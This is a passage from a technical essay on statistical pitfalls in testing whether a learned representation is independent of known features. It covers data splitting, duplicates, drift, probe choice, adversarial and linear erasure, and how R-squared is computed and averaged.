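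Real encoders are unlikely to memorise so completely, but partial suppression also distorts the score. If the probe learns to predict 0.1g, it scores 0.11 on new recordings. If the encoder overcorrects and the probe learns −0.1g, it scores −0.13. Comparison with a baseline model does not reveal this distortion. The baseline encoder had no penalty to make it suppress f on its training data, so the probe works normally on it, and the penalty looks more effective than it is.

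According to the appendix of the 2020 study, Beer and colleagues used fresh data for the probe that checked whether g was still useful, but not for the one that checked independence. The independence probe's near-zero scores could therefore mean that g is independent of the known features, or that the dependence was suppressed only on the training data.

Other results from the study suggest that the penalty on the RR features probably did largely carry over to new recordings. RR features alone predict atrial fibrillation with 93.9% accuracy, but the label probe reached only 57% using g from the encoder with the RR penalty. If g still contained most of the RR information on new recordings, that probe should have done much better, even with its small training set.

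The sleep result has no such support. The frequency bands alone gave 69.5% accuracy, while g alone gave 90.3%. These label accuracies are compatible with g containing a lot of frequency information or none.

The remedy is to divide data that the encoder never saw into parts for training, tuning and testing the probe. With recordings from 10,000 people, the division might look like this:

| Part | People | Use |
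|---|---|---|
| Encoder training | 5,000 | Fit the encoder, including its penalty |
| Encoder tuning | 1,000 | Choose when to stop training and similar settings |
| Probe training | 2,000 | Fit the probe to the frozen representation |
| Probe tuning | 500 | Choose the probe's settings |
| Probe test | 500 | Compare encoders with different penalties |
| Final test | 1,000 | Score the chosen encoder once |

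When data are scarce, cross-validation within the fresh part makes better use of them. Beer and colleagues cross-validated their label probe and could have done the same for the independence probe. A useful check is to train one probe on the encoder's training examples and another on an equal number of fresh examples, then score both on the same test set. If the second does clearly better, the suppression has not fully generalized to fresh data.

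The EEG audit also trained its probes on the same partition as the models' final classifiers. That is less worrying, because those models had no penalty that would suppress the known features on particular examples.

### Splitting by person, recording, site or document

Recordings from one person resemble each other, so testing a probe on the same people it was trained on can make an independent representation look dependent. Suppose heart rates have a variance of 100, of which 80 comes from differences between people and 20 from changes within each person. Suppose also that g contains only the shape of a person's heartbeat, which is distinctive but unrelated to heart rate in the wider population. If everyone has recordings in both the training and test sets, a flexible probe can learn the average heart rate that goes with each person's heartbeat shape and score up to 0.8. It would score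 about 0 or less on new people.

The solution is to keep all of a person's recordings in one part, and to use the same grouping for the encoder and the probe. *PTB-XL, a large publicly available electrocardiography dataset* comes with ten recommended parts that follow this rule. The issue may not arise in the 2020 heart data. Charlton's *Physionet CinC 2017 Challenge Dataset* lists 8,528 subjects, slightly more than the 8,482 recordings the study used. If that count is right, splitting by recording is nearly the same as splitting by person.

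For the sleep data, Beer and colleagues took 5% of each patient's 30-second segments. They kept the mix of sleep stages the same in each part of the split, but they don't mention keeping each patient's segments in the same part. Seven hours of sleep contain 840 segments, so a patient would contribute about 42, and a random split would put nearly every patient in both the training and test sets. This could have raised the baseline model's score of 0.72. It could also have made the penalty look more effective, because the encoder would already have learned to suppress the frequency bands on other segments from the same patients.

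The right unit to split by depends on the claim. To claim that g is independent of f at hospitals that contributed no data, a researcher has to hold out entire hospitals. A score from a single held-out hospital is weak evidence because that hospital may be unusual. Passages from one document share a subject and an author, so they belong on the same side of the split, as do overlapping segments of a recording.

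### Duplicates

If identical copies of a recording fall on both sides of a split, they can cause errors in either direction. A probe can memorise the recording's known features and repeat them for the copy, which makes g look dependent on those features. If the encoder was penalised for dependence, training has already suppressed the dependence for the copy in the test set, so g can look independent.

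The 2020 heart study may have had this problem. It had 771 recordings with atrial fibrillation and 7,711 others, so balancing them by duplication required about ten copies of each atrial fibrillation recording. Beer and colleagues describe the upsampling first and then write that the dataset "was further split", with 70% for training and 15% each for validation and testing. If they upsampled before splitting, the chance that none of a test copy's nine duplicates was in the training set was about 2 in 100,000 (0.3⁹).

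One number in the study suggests that the team split the data before duplicating recordings. The study's activation maps are averages over 3,839 heartbeats from all the atrial fibrillation recordings in the test set, which last about half a minute on average. If duplication came first, the test set would contain about 1,157 of these recordings, with only 3.3 beats each, which is too few for half a minute. If the test set contained only originals, there would be about 116, with 33 beats each, or roughly 63 beats per minute, which is a plausible heart rate. But the team might have removed copies just for the maps, so the order remains uncertain, and anyone who reuses the study's public code should check it.

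The safe order is to remove duplicates, split by person, and then copy rare cases within the training part only. Finding near-duplicates, such as the same recording saved at two sampling rates, requires searching for unusually similar inputs. The probe may not need balanced classes, because it predicts f, not the label. Baj et al. (2023) advise against balancing in clinical prediction models, where predicted probabilities need to match real frequencies. If the claim is about a balanced population, weighting the rare cases gives the same mix without copies.

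### Slow drift in time

Two unrelated quantities can appear closely related if both change slowly. In 2021, the neuroscientist Guido Meijer reported that 70% of neurons in the mouse brain correlated with the price of cryptocurrency. The Transmitter's *Nonsense correlations and how to avoid them* explains that he meant this as a satire of the error. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018), in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, showed that the error can also affect real research. They simulated neurons whose firing rates wandered at random, and a standard analysis wrongly classified some of them as representing the value of an animal's choices.

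Drift reduces the number of independent observations. *Response outcome gates the effect of spontaneous cortical state fluctuations* notes that two randomly fluctuating variables will generally correlate in a sample unless it contains enough independent observations. Suppose two unrelated series each have 1,000 segments, and neighbouring values within each series have a correlation of 0.99 that fades steadily with distance. An estimate of the correlation between the two series is then only about as precise as one from ten independent pairs, so correlations of around 0.3 or -0.3 are common. Since g has 512 numbers, some will probably correlate strongly with f by chance.

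Held-out data do not necessarily help. Harris (2020), in *Nonsense correlations in neuroscience*, simulated ten drifting neurons over 200 trials and tried to predict behaviour that he had generated independently of them. One version of the behaviour switched between two states, and the other drifted continuously. The table gives the share of simulations in which the predictions on held-out trials were better than guessing the average:

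| How Harris split the trials | Two-state behaviour | Drifting behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 100% | 100% |
| In blocks of consecutive trials | 54% | 92% |
| Training on earlier trials, testing on later ones | 1% | 61% |

A random split fails because each test trial lies between training trials with almost the same values. Holding out whole blocks of trials, or training on earlier trials and testing on later ones, puts more distance between the training and test trials, but a trend can continue across the gap.

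Harris defines a real correlation as one that holds across repeats of the experiment, with the same prediction weights each time. For a probe, this means training on some recordings and testing on others. A trend that occurs in every recording still counts as dependence across segments. For example, if heart rate and signal strength both fall during every night, signal strength helps predict the heart rate of a randomly chosen segment.

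With at least five long recordings made under the same conditions, a researcher can also use what Harris calls session permutation. This compares how well g from one recording predicts f from that recording with how well it predicts f from the others. Accidental drift and a shared nightly trend should improve both predictions equally, so the method tests only for a relation beyond that trend.

For a single recording, Harris suggests comparing a segment of one series with the simultaneous segment of the other and with segments shifted in time. This requires at least one series to be stationary, meaning its statistical behaviour does not change over time. The cautious version of his test gave false positives in fewer than 3% of simulations. It detected every real relation with the two-state behaviour and 89% of real relations with the drifting behaviour.

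The most reliable method in Harris's comparison generates new random versions of one series using the rule that produced the original. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* did this for the side on which a stimulus appeared. This method rarely suits a probe, because known features come from the recording, not a randomiser. Shuffling individual time points is not a substitute, because it destroys the slow structure and makes the range of chance correlations far too narrow, as *Modeling and Interpreting Correlations, Null Distributions and Significance Levels in Neural Tracking* (2026) found.

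### Choosing the penalty's strength with the same score

Beer and colleagues trained heart networks with different values of λ, the penalty's strength, and compared their accuracy on the label with the R-squared for predicting f. They chose 500 because it gave good results on both measures. No fixed value worked for the sleep data, so they trained without the penalty for 20 passes through the data and then adjusted λ at every step. They kept this scheme because it also gave good results on both measures.

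Choosing the encoder with the lowest score is reasonable, but that score is no longer a fair estimate. Suppose ten encoders all have a true R-squared of 0.05, and each measured score has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.03. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the lowest of the ten scores will average about 0.004. The researcher would choose that encoder and report almost perfect independence, although a new test would give 0.05 on average.

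Beer and colleagues generally tuned on validation data, but they don't say which data they used to compute the R-squared values in this comparison. If they used the test recordings, the reported scores are biased towards independence. Even if they used validation recordings, they probably trained every candidate's probe on the encoder's training data, so the selection could favour the encoder that best suppressed f on that data.

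A final test set avoids this bias if the researcher uses it only once, after fixing λ, the feature list, the transformations and the probe's settings. Fixing the feature list matters because dropping a feature after seeing its high score is also selection. With enough data, it is better to train the final probe on new examples too, since the researcher may have chosen an encoder partly because its probe got an unhelpful training sample by chance. If the researcher adjusts λ after seeing the final score, they need another untouched test set before claiming independence.

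## Choosing and training the predictor

After splitting the data, the researcher chooses a probe and trains it. Most mistakes at this step weaken the probe, which makes a dependent representation look independent.

### Five kinds of probe

Ridge regression is the usual linear probe. It predicts a known feature from a weighted sum of the numbers in g plus a constant, using the weights that minimise

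(sum of squared errors on the training data) + α × (sum of squared weights)

At α = 0, ridge regression is ordinary least squares. As α grows, the weights shrink towards zero and the predictions move towards the mean. A formula gives the best weights directly, so training is fast and always gives the same result. Ridge can find a feature that is spread thinly over hundreds of numbers, but it misses relations with no overall slope, such as f = g² − 1.

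Quadratic regression finds that relation by adding the square of every number in g, and the product of every pair, as extra inputs. A representation with 512 numbers has 131,328 squares and products, so researchers often compress g first to the directions in which it varies most. Keeping 50 directions leaves only 1,275 squares and products. However, the compression may discard a direction in which g hardly varies, even if that direction determines f.

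Kernel ridge regression finds curved relations without a list of extra inputs. It predicts f for a new recording from how similar its g is to the representation of each training recording, g₁ to gₙ:

prediction = a₁k(g, g₁) + a₂k(g, g₂) + … + aₙk(g, gₙ)

Training sets the weights a₁ to aₙ. A common similarity function is k(g, g′) = exp(−‖g − g′‖² / 2s²), which is 1 for identical representations and falls towards 0 as they move apart. With enough data, this method can approximate any continuous relation. But if f depends on only one of the 512 numbers, the other 511 dominate the distances, so the method may need more recordings than anyone has.

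A decision tree splits the recordings by one number at a time, for example by whether the 17th number is above 0.3, and predicts the average of f in each final group. Boosting adds trees one after another, each fitted to the errors that remain. Boosted trees are good at thresholds and combinations of a few numbers, but poor at a weighted sum of forty numbers, because they have to approximate a smooth slope with many small steps. They can also miss a simple product. If f is the product of two independent coin flips in g, each coded as +1 or −1, splitting on either flip alone doesn't reduce the error, so the usual search has no basis for choosing the first split.

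A small neural network computes many weighted sums of g, sets the negative ones to zero and combines the results, often through a second layer of the same kind. It can therefore predict a feature from a weighted sum of many numbers in g, even when the relation is curved. Beer and colleagues used a network with about 83,000 adjustable weights to predict the eight RR features. Its accuracy depends on the random starting weights, the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) and the length of training, and a badly trained network can do worse than ridge.

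None of these is the strongest for every relation, so it makes sense to try several.

### How much data a probe needs

Suppose f and the d numbers in g are jointly normal, and the best linear probe would score R² with unlimited data. A probe fit by ordinary least squares on n examples then has, on average, about (n − 1)/(n − d − 1) times the squared error of the best one, so it beats guessing the mean only if n is greater than about d/R². With 512 numbers in g, that is about 1,400 examples if R² is 0.36, and about 10,000 if R² is 0.05.

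Ridge regression needs less training data. The table gives approximate expected scores on new data when the 512 numbers are unrelated to one another and have equal variance, with α set to its best value.

| Training examples | Best score 0.36: least squares | Best score 0.36: ridge | Best score 0.05: least squares | Best score 0.05: ridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −0.31 | 0.16 | −0.95 | 0.005 |
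| 5,000 | 0.29 | 0.30 | −0.06 | 0.02 |
| 20,000 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

With 1,000 examples, even a perfectly tuned ridge probe would score 0.005 on a representation whose true linear score is 0.05, and most readers would take a score that low to mean the representation is independent of the features.

Real representations are often easier to read, because their numbers are correlated and a feature may lie along one of the main directions of variation. In *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models*, Steier (2026) trained ridge probes on several models' representations of small molecules to predict an energy gap between two of a molecule's electron orbitals, using between 25 and 1,500 molecules. With 100 molecules, MACE's 256-number representation scored highest, at 0.584. With 1,500, it scored 0.786 and ANI-2x's 1,008-number representation scored 0.804, so a comparison using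 only 100 molecules would have ranked these two models incorrectly.

Trees, kernels and networks have no equally simple rule. Instead, one can train the probe on a quarter, a half and all of the training data, and check whether the validation score is still rising. If it is, a low score may only mean that the probe needs more data. A flat curve suggests that more data would not help, though a network sometimes finds a complicated relation only once the training set is large enough.

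### One probe for all the features, or one for each

Beer and colleagues trained one network with an output for every known feature. With ridge, this gives the same predictions as training a separate model for each feature, as long as α is the same for every feature, because each output has its own weights. In a neural network, the outputs share the hidden layers, which can make the predictions better or worse.

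Using one network to predict all the features helps when the features are related. All eight RR features come from the times of the heartbeats, so a hidden layer that recovers information about those times is useful for predicting all of them. Eight separate networks would each have to learn that information from the same limited data.

Sharing hidden layers makes predictions worse for a feature that has little in common with the others. If seven outputs measure variability and the eighth measures the shape of a wave, most of the error comes from the seven, so training mostly fits the hidden layers to them. The problem is worse for rare features. If a feature is present in 1% of recordings, about 72% of randomly drawn batches of 32 contain no example of it, yet the other features still change the shared weights at every step. Stopping training when the average error is lowest also hurts accuracy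 on the rare feature, which may need many more passes through the data.

The features' units also affect how well a joint network learns to predict each one. The median RR interval might have a standard deviation of 100 milliseconds, while the share of intervals that differ from the previous one by more than 50 milliseconds might have a standard deviation of 0.2. The squared errors then differ by a factor of about 250,000, so training will do very little to reduce the error on the share. Dividing each feature by its standard deviation in the training data fixes this.

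Separate probes also allow a different α for each feature. Under the assumptions of the table above, the best α for a feature with a true score of 0.05 is about eleven times the best α for one with a true score of 0.36. A single shared α can't be best for both, and it will usually suit the features that are easiest to predict. For a few dozen features, the safe option that takes the least compute is to train both a joint network and separate ones, then use whichever does better on the validation data for each feature.

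### A tuning routine

The following routine takes a few hours on an ordinary workstation for a few thousand recordings.

1. Scale every number in g and every known feature, using means and standard deviations from the probe's training data.
2. Fit ridge for each feature with many values of α. Steier tried 20, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from 0.001 to 1,000,000. If the best value is at the end of the range, extend the range.
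3. Fit quadratic or kernel ridge, tuning α and, for the kernel, the width s. The median distance between recordings is a common starting point for s.
4. Fit boosted trees with different depths, numbers of trees and learning rates. In one check, Steier used four depths, three numbers of trees and three learning rates, which makes 36 combinations.
5. Check that the neural network can learn at all by training it on about 100 recordings without any restraint. It should fit them almost perfectly. If it can't, there is probably a programming error or an unsuitable learning rate.
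6. Train networks with one to three hidden layers and several widths and learning rates. Stop each run when its validation error has not improved for a while, and repeat the best settings from several random starts.
7. For each feature, choose the probe with the best validation score and score it once on the test data.

The last step guards against the opposite mistake of making an independent representation look dependent. Picking the best of 20 probes by test score would make the result too high, for the same reason that picking the encoder with the lowest score makes it too low.

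The researcher should repeat the full process of choosing and training the predictor for each encoder. Beer and colleagues instead used the same settings for every encoder: 40 passes through the data, batches of 32 and a learning rate of 0.0003. This makes the encoders simple to compare, but settings that work well on the baseline model may not suit the penalised one. Any relation that remains after a penalty is likely to be weak, and a predictor usually needs stronger regularisation and more data to detect a weak relation.

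### The dispute over strong probes

Researchers disagree about how powerful a probe should be, mainly because they use probes to answer different questions.

Studies of language models often train a predictor, called a probe, to test whether a model encodes something, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, pointed out that a powerful probe might learn the task itself. They gave each distinct word a random label and trained probes to predict it. A probe that does well at this must be memorising words, because the labels have no other pattern. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random one, and recommended probes with high selectivity, which in practice favours simple probes.

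Pimentel and colleagues argued in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) that researchers should use the best-performing probe they can find. Any probe estimates only a lower bound on how much information a representation contains about a feature, and the best probe gives the closest bound. They saw little reason to worry that a probe has "learned the task", because it could not perform the task without information from the representation.

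Both positions are reasonable for their own purpose. Suppose an encoder just copies the raw heart recording into g. A large network could learn to find the beats in g and compute the heart rate. Few people would say that the encoder had discovered heart rate, since the probe computed it. But g is not independent of heart rate, and an independence test that used only a linear probe might miss that.

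A claim of independence needs the strongest probe the researcher can train, because a better probe might succeed even after many others have failed. A single probe that really predicts the feature f from the representation g is enough to refute the claim.

Hewitt and Liang's concern about memorisation still applies to heart recordings, but splitting the data by person addresses most of it. A predictor can learn their random labels by memorising words, because the same words appear in the training and test data. With heart recordings, it could memorise people instead, but this doesn't help on the test data if no person appears in both sets.

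### When the training adversary fails but a new probe succeeds

Some researchers remove information from a representation by training the encoder against an adversary, a second network that tries to predict the unwanted attribute. The adversary resembles a probe, but its failure to predict the attribute does not necessarily mean that the attribute is gone.

In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) showed why this is a mistake. They trained an encoder to predict whether a tweet had contained a positive or a negative emoji, while an adversary tried to predict the race of the tweet's author from the representation. The race labels were estimates based on location and wording. Both groups were equally common, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. When the encoder was trained without the adversary, a probe predicted race with 64.5% accuracy.

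After 50 passes of adversarial training, the adversary's accuracy was 49.0%. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new network with the same architecture on the same data, which reached 56.0%. On 166,000 tweets not used in the adversarial training, it reached 59.7%. This fits the earlier warning about reusing the encoder's training data, which Elazar and Goldberg call the worst possible case for the probe.

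The gap likely exists because the encoder keeps changing to counter the current adversary, so the adversary has to keep adjusting. A new probe can train for as long as necessary on a fixed encoder.

Making the adversary stronger helped only partly. Hidden layers of up to 8,000 units did not reduce the leak of race information in this task. Using five adversaries at once lowered the new probe's accuracy to 54.8%, but with ten the encoder could not learn its main task. Elazar and Goldberg concluded that researchers should never trust the adversary's own score and should check it with a separately trained probe, preferably on unseen data. Beer and colleagues followed the first half of this advice.

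*Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, 2019), which Elazar co-authored, repeated the experiments on age and gender but not race. On tweets by new authors from the same collection, the probes reached 53.45% for age and 53.74% for gender after adversarial training, still better than chance. On other collections of text, most results were close to 50%, such as the same probes' 50.26% and 49.28% on hotel reviews. The main exception was age in blogs, at 55.12%.

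Barrett and colleagues concluded that the probes had relied on patterns specific to one sample. The probes' success therefore shows that g depended on age and gender in that collection of tweets, but perhaps not in other texts. The result doesn't establish that g is independent of age and gender in the other texts either, because Barrett and colleagues tested those texts with probes trained on tweets. A probe trained on hotel reviews might have found a different relation there.

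### What closed-form linear erasure guarantees

With *LEACE*, a researcher can remove linear information from a finished representation by a formula, without an adversary. The method has three steps:

1. Rescale and rotate g so that all its directions are uncorrelated and have equal variance.
2. Delete the directions that have any covariance with the known features.
3. Undo the rescaling and rotation.

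This edit brings every covariance between g and f to zero on the data used to fit it, and it changes g as little as any linear edit that does so can, measured by mean squared distance. Removing 15 known features deletes at most 15 directions. In one experiment, after the method removed gender from a language model's representations of short biographies, linear classifiers could predict gender no better than chance, while accuracy in predicting the person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

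The guarantee is strongest for categories, where no linear probe can beat a constant guess under any convex measure of error, and most common measures are convex. For numerical features such as heart rate, it covers only squared error. A linear probe that minimises absolute error might still beat a constant guess if the median of f changes with g while its mean does not. The guarantee also doesn't cover ranking. He and colleagues note that a weighted sum of g can have the same average in two groups and still tend to rank one group above the other, because the groups' values may be distributed differently around that average.

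The guarantee does not cover nonlinear probes. *LEACE* reports that earlier attempts to erase nonlinear information with one kernel did not protect well against probes that used other kernels. It conjectures that no practical method can block every nonlinear probe without destroying useful information, unless one knows in detail how the data arose. It also raises the question of whether a network trained under a linear constraint would learn to store the forbidden information nonlinearly.

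A more recent experiment suggests that this can happen. In *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views*, Tello Ayala, Perlis and colleagues (2026) studied what a network learns from raw data beyond what an expert's summary contains. They made artificial images from four patches of texture and set the strength of each patch with its own random factor. A second image stood for the expert's summary and contained a noisy version of one factor, A, that had a correlation of 0.95 with A itself. During training, their method repeatedly removed from the raw image's representation every direction whose correlation with the expert representation was 0.4 or more.

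In a comparison network without the removal, a linear probe recovered A with an R-squared of 0.826. With the removal, the linear score averaged 0.051 over five training runs (standard deviation 0.092). A quadratic probe still scored 0.818 (standard deviation 0.057), so A was largely recoverable despite the low linear score. Since the expert's version of A is A plus unrelated noise, the quadratic probe would score about 0.74 on that version (0.95² × 0.818).

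The label in this experiment depended partly on A, so the encoder could improve its predictions by keeping A in a form that the removal did not affect. Tello Ayala and colleagues did not test whether this was the cause. They claim only that their method reduces linear recovery, and say that what remains may still depend on the expert's summary. Similarly, in their hospital data, linear probes became much worse at recovering the psychiatric codes in the expert's summary, but nonlinear recovery stayed substantial.

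### Inflated trees or incomplete removal?

Steier met the same gap between linear and nonlinear probes and drew the opposite lesson from it. The aim was to find out how much molecular models represent about a molecule's geometry, apart from its composition. Steier therefore removed composition, meaning the share of each element and the number of atoms, from five models' representations of 2,000 molecules. As a check, probes then tried to predict average atomic mass, which depends only on the shares of the elements. Ridge scored between −0.005 and −0.003 for all five models. Boosted trees scored far higher:

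| Model | Boosted trees, average atomic mass |
|---|---|
| SchNet | about 0.43 |
| ViSNet | about 0.58 |
| MACE | 0.677 |
| DimeNet++ | 0.705 |
| ANI-2x | 0.953 |

Steier calls the trees' scores inflated, says they "should be zero", cites Hewitt and Liang's concern about powerful probes, and recommends linear probes as the main measure after any such removal. The other reading is that the scores were accurate, because the procedure had removed only linear information about composition and the trees detected the nonlinear information that remained.

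Steier's own explanation supports this second reading. According to Steier, the removal leaves in place interactions between features that still track composition, and a flexible probe can use them. The scores are inflated as a measure of geometry, since atomic mass has nothing to do with geometry. But they correctly reflect the dependence on composition that a test of independence is supposed to find, and the near-zero ridge scores are misleading because they miss it.

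Neither reading explains what happened when Steier shuffled the representations among the molecules, which should destroy any real relation. Ridge scored −0.003, but trees on ANI-2x still scored 0.359, and no probe should score that high on held-out molecules after shuffling.

The removal step itself may let a tree predict composition from the edited representation. This step uses linear regression on all 2,000 molecules to predict each number in the representation from composition, then subtracts the prediction. Each molecule's edited representation therefore depends directly on its composition. Suppose one number in the representation, g, is always +1 or −1 and is unrelated to a composition feature f. In a finite sample, the regression will still give a small accidental slope, say 0.02, so the edited value will be g − 0.02f. For a molecule with f = 1.5, that is 0.97 or −1.03. The offset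 from the nearest whole number is −0.02f, which gives f exactly. A linear probe can't use this offset, but a tree can separate 0.97 from 0.98 with a single split.

ANI-2x would be especially vulnerable, because many of its 1,008 numbers may hardly vary among these small molecules, so tiny subtractions would stand out. This explanation works only if Steier shuffled the representations before removing composition, and the paper doesn't give the order. If the shuffling came afterwards, something else must be at fault. Either way, the tree scores are good evidence that linear removal did not make the edited representations independent of composition, but weaker evidence about what the models had stored nonlinearly.

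Fitting the regression only on the training molecules would not solve the problem, because the subtraction would still need the true composition of every test molecule. Steier describes the procedure as equivalent to *LEACE*, but it matches Oracle LEACE, a variant in that paper's appendix that uses the true features of every example. Standard LEACE needs the true features only for fitting. It then computes the edited representation from g alone, and a fixed function of g cannot contain more information about f than g does. If trees still predicted atomic mass on new molecules after standard LEACE, the information must have come from the model.

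## Computing R-squared and averaging it across features

After the probe predicts the known features of the held-out recordings, the researcher computes an R-squared for each feature and usually combines these scores into one number. R-squared has more than one formula, and the scores can be combined in several ways, so the same predictions can make a representation look dependent on the features or independent of them, depending on the researcher's choices.

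### R-squared and squared correlation

As before, the score for a single known feature is

R² = 1 − SSE/SST

where SSE is the probe's total squared error and SST is that of predicting the mean. Some studies instead report r², the square of the correlation between the predictions and the true values. A correlation measures how closely the two follow a straight line, whatever the line's slope and height. It therefore ignores errors of scale and offset, and its square is never negative.

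Suppose again that four recordings have heart rates of 60, 70, 80 and 90. If a probe predicts 160, 170, 180 and 190, r² is 1, but R-squared is 1 − 40,000/500 = −79. If it predicts 90, 80, 70 and 60, r² is again 1 and R-squared is −3.

When SST uses the mean of the held-out data, the following identity links the two measures:

R² = r² − (s_p/s_f − r)² − (b/s_f)²

Here s_p and s_f are the standard deviations of the predictions and the true values, and b is the difference between their means. Both subtracted terms are squares, so R-squared never exceeds r². In *Cell-Type-Specific Expression Is Hard to Predict from Bulk*, Naveh, Miller and Keinan (2026) predicted how active genes are in particular cell types from measurements of mixed tissue. They chose R-squared over correlation because R-squared penalises errors of scale and offset.

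The confusion probably persists because the two measures are equal when a least-squares model is scored on its own training data. Tipton (2026) explains in *Designing for Prediction* that this equality follows from how least squares chooses its weights, and that it doesn't hold for new cases. An overfitted model's predictions vary too much, which lowers R-squared more than r². Tipton shows that when a least-squares model predicts only as well as the mean, so R-squared is about 0, r² is still about half the best linear model's score. In the earlier example with 512 numbers in g, about 1,400 training examples and a best score of 0.36, r² would be about 0.18. With a well-chosen ridge penalty, the two measures nearly agree.

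This makes the correlation a useful addition to R-squared in a test of independence. If f and g are independent, no function of g correlates with f, so any correlation beyond chance is evidence of dependence, even if the predictions are badly scaled. In the earlier example of an encoder that overcorrects on its training recordings, the probe learned to predict −0.1g, although g was 0.6f + 0.8e on new recordings. R-squared was −0.13, which many readers would take as a sign of independence, but the predictions had a correlation of −0.6 with f.

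Reporting the correlation with its sign is better than squaring it. A clear negative correlation suggests that the relation reversed between the probe's training data and the held-out data, and squaring hides this. Squaring also turns chance correlations of either sign into positive scores, so even if the predictions are unrelated to the feature, r² computed on m held-out recordings averages 1/(m − 1), or 0.05 when m is 21.

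Beer and colleagues call their score a squared correlation, but three of their reported averages are negative, so they must have used 1 − SSE/SST. *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026) avoids this confusion by writing 1 − SSE/SST as Q², as is usual in research on how strongly drugs bind to their targets.

The order of the inputs matters too, because R-squared is not symmetric. According to its documentation, scikit-learn's *r2_score*, a widely used Python function, needs the true values first. If a well-calibrated probe has an R-squared of 0.2, swapping the true values and the predictions gives −3.

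### Which mean the probe has to beat

The mean in SST can come from the training data or the test data. scikit-learn uses the mean of the values it is scoring, which is the test mean.

The test mean is a slightly unfair competitor, because it is the best possible constant in hindsight and nobody could have known it in advance. A probe that finds nothing in g and predicts the training mean will therefore score a little below zero. For a normally distributed feature, n training recordings and m test recordings, its average score is

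−(1 + m/n)/(m − 3)

This is about −0.07 with 80 training and 20 test recordings, enough to cancel a weak but real relation, and about −0.001 with 4,000 and 1,000. The 2020 heart study had more than 1,200 test recordings, so this effect alone is unlikely to explain its score of −0.082.

Hawinkel, Waegeman and Maere (2023), in *The out-of-sample R²*, prefer the training mean as the baseline. They define R-squared by comparing two models fitted to the same data, one that uses the predictors and one that ignores them. The second model predicts the training mean, and its expected squared error is (n + 1)/n times the variance of the feature, where the extra 1/n comes from estimating the mean from n examples. Under this definition, a probe that always predicts the training mean scores exactly 0.

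The choice of mean matters more when the test data come from a different source than the training data. Suppose the average heart rate is 75 in the training data and 80 at a new hospital, where the rates have a variance of 100. The probe explains 20 of that 100 but is 5 beats too low on average, so its mean squared error is 80 + 25 = 105. Its R-squared against the test mean is 1 − 105/100 = −0.05, which makes g look independent of heart rate. Predicting the training mean gives a mean squared error of 100 + 25 = 125, so the probe's R-squared against the training mean is 1 − 105/125 = 0.16.

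Using the training mean can also inflate a probe's score. Suppose g encodes only which type of device made the recording, and the probe has learned that the new hospital's type goes with an average heart rate of 80. It predicts 80 for everyone there and scores 1 − 100/125 = 0.2, although it cannot distinguish between the hospital's patients. The score reflects real dependence across hospitals, but not within the new one. The training mean is the better choice for a random split, but for a new site both scores are worth reporting.

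Cross-validation brings the same problem in another form. Researchers often collect the predictions from all the parts and compute SST with the mean of the whole dataset, which includes the recordings being predicted. Žliobaitė and Tatti (2016), in *A note on adjusting R² for using with cross-validation*, worked out the effect when each part is a single recording. Predicting the training mean then scores

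R²(naive) = 1 − (n/(n − 1))²

whatever the feature is. With 20 recordings this is −0.108. To correct a score, they subtract R²(naive) from it and divide by 1 − R²(naive), so a score of −0.05 from 20 recordings becomes 0.05.

Some researchers instead compute R-squared separately in each part and average the results. In simulations with 20 to 100 samples, Hawinkel and colleagues found that this average was highly variable, and far too low in small samples when each part used its own mean. Some of the bias remained even with 100 samples. By the formula above for the test mean, a probe with no predictive power would average about −0.16 if 100 recordings were divided into ten parts. In the simulations, adding up the squared errors over all the parts before dividing once gave unbiased scores.

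R-squared measured against the test mean is undefined for a feature that is constant in the test data. By default, scikit-learn reports 1 if the predictions are exactly right and 0 otherwise. In the documentation's example, three true values are all −2. Predicting −2 each time scores 1, but if one prediction is off by a hundred-millionth, the score is 0. Either score could mislead a reader, and a 1 would add 0.125 to an average over eight features. Setting `force_finite` to False leaves the score undefined, so the researcher notices the problem.

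### How an average can hide a dependent feature

With a plain average, which gives every feature equal weight, a few negative scores can cancel a large positive one.

Suppose the probe's R-squared is 0.45 for one of seven known features and −0.09 for each of the other six. The average is (0.45 − 0.54)/7 = −0.013, which looks like independence. But for the first feature, the predictions have a correlation of at least 0.67 with the true values, so g clearly contains information about it.

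In a second example, one of eight features scores 0.20 and the other seven score −0.008, so the average is (0.20 − 0.056)/8 = 0.018. The 2020 study published the same average for the eight RR features. It gives only averages, so readers cannot tell whether all the scores were close to 0.018 or one was much higher. A single high score is not very likely because the RR features overlap so much, although the entropy measure might be an exception.

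In general, if K features have a known average, and all but one of them average a, the remaining feature scores

K × (average) − (K − 1) × a

The heart network with a penalty on both groups had 15 features and an average R-squared of −0.007. If 14 of them had scored −0.04, the last would have scored about 0.46.

An average can also hide widespread dependence. If seven features have an R-squared of 0.3 and the eighth has −2.1, perhaps because of a few very inaccurate predictions, the average is 0.

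### Clipping, the median and the maximum

One remedy is to clip the scores by replacing every negative score with zero before averaging, as the EEG audit also did. The best possible R-squared is never negative, so a negative score reflects a flaw in the probe or bad luck in the sample, and it should not cancel evidence about another feature. In the seven-feature example, clipping raises the average from −0.013 to 0.064.

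However, clipping also makes independent representations look slightly dependent, because it sets negative scores to zero but keeps the scores that are positive by chance. If the true scores are all zero and the measured ones vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.03, the clipped average will be about 0.012. Clipping the average instead of the individual scores is worse, because negative scores have already cancelled out positive ones, and the resulting average of −0.013 becomes 0.

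The median is the middle score when the features are sorted by score. It limits the effect of one extreme value, such as the −2.1 above, but it can hide high scores on almost half the features. If three of eight features score 0.6 and five score 0, the median is 0.

The maximum R-squared across features is the natural choice for testing a claim of independence, since a single predictable feature refutes the claim. But the highest of many scores will be above zero by chance alone, so the maximum needs a correction for the number of features.

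The table compares the rules on the two examples and on a third. In the third, all eight features are independent of g, but by chance four score 0.03 and four score −0.03.

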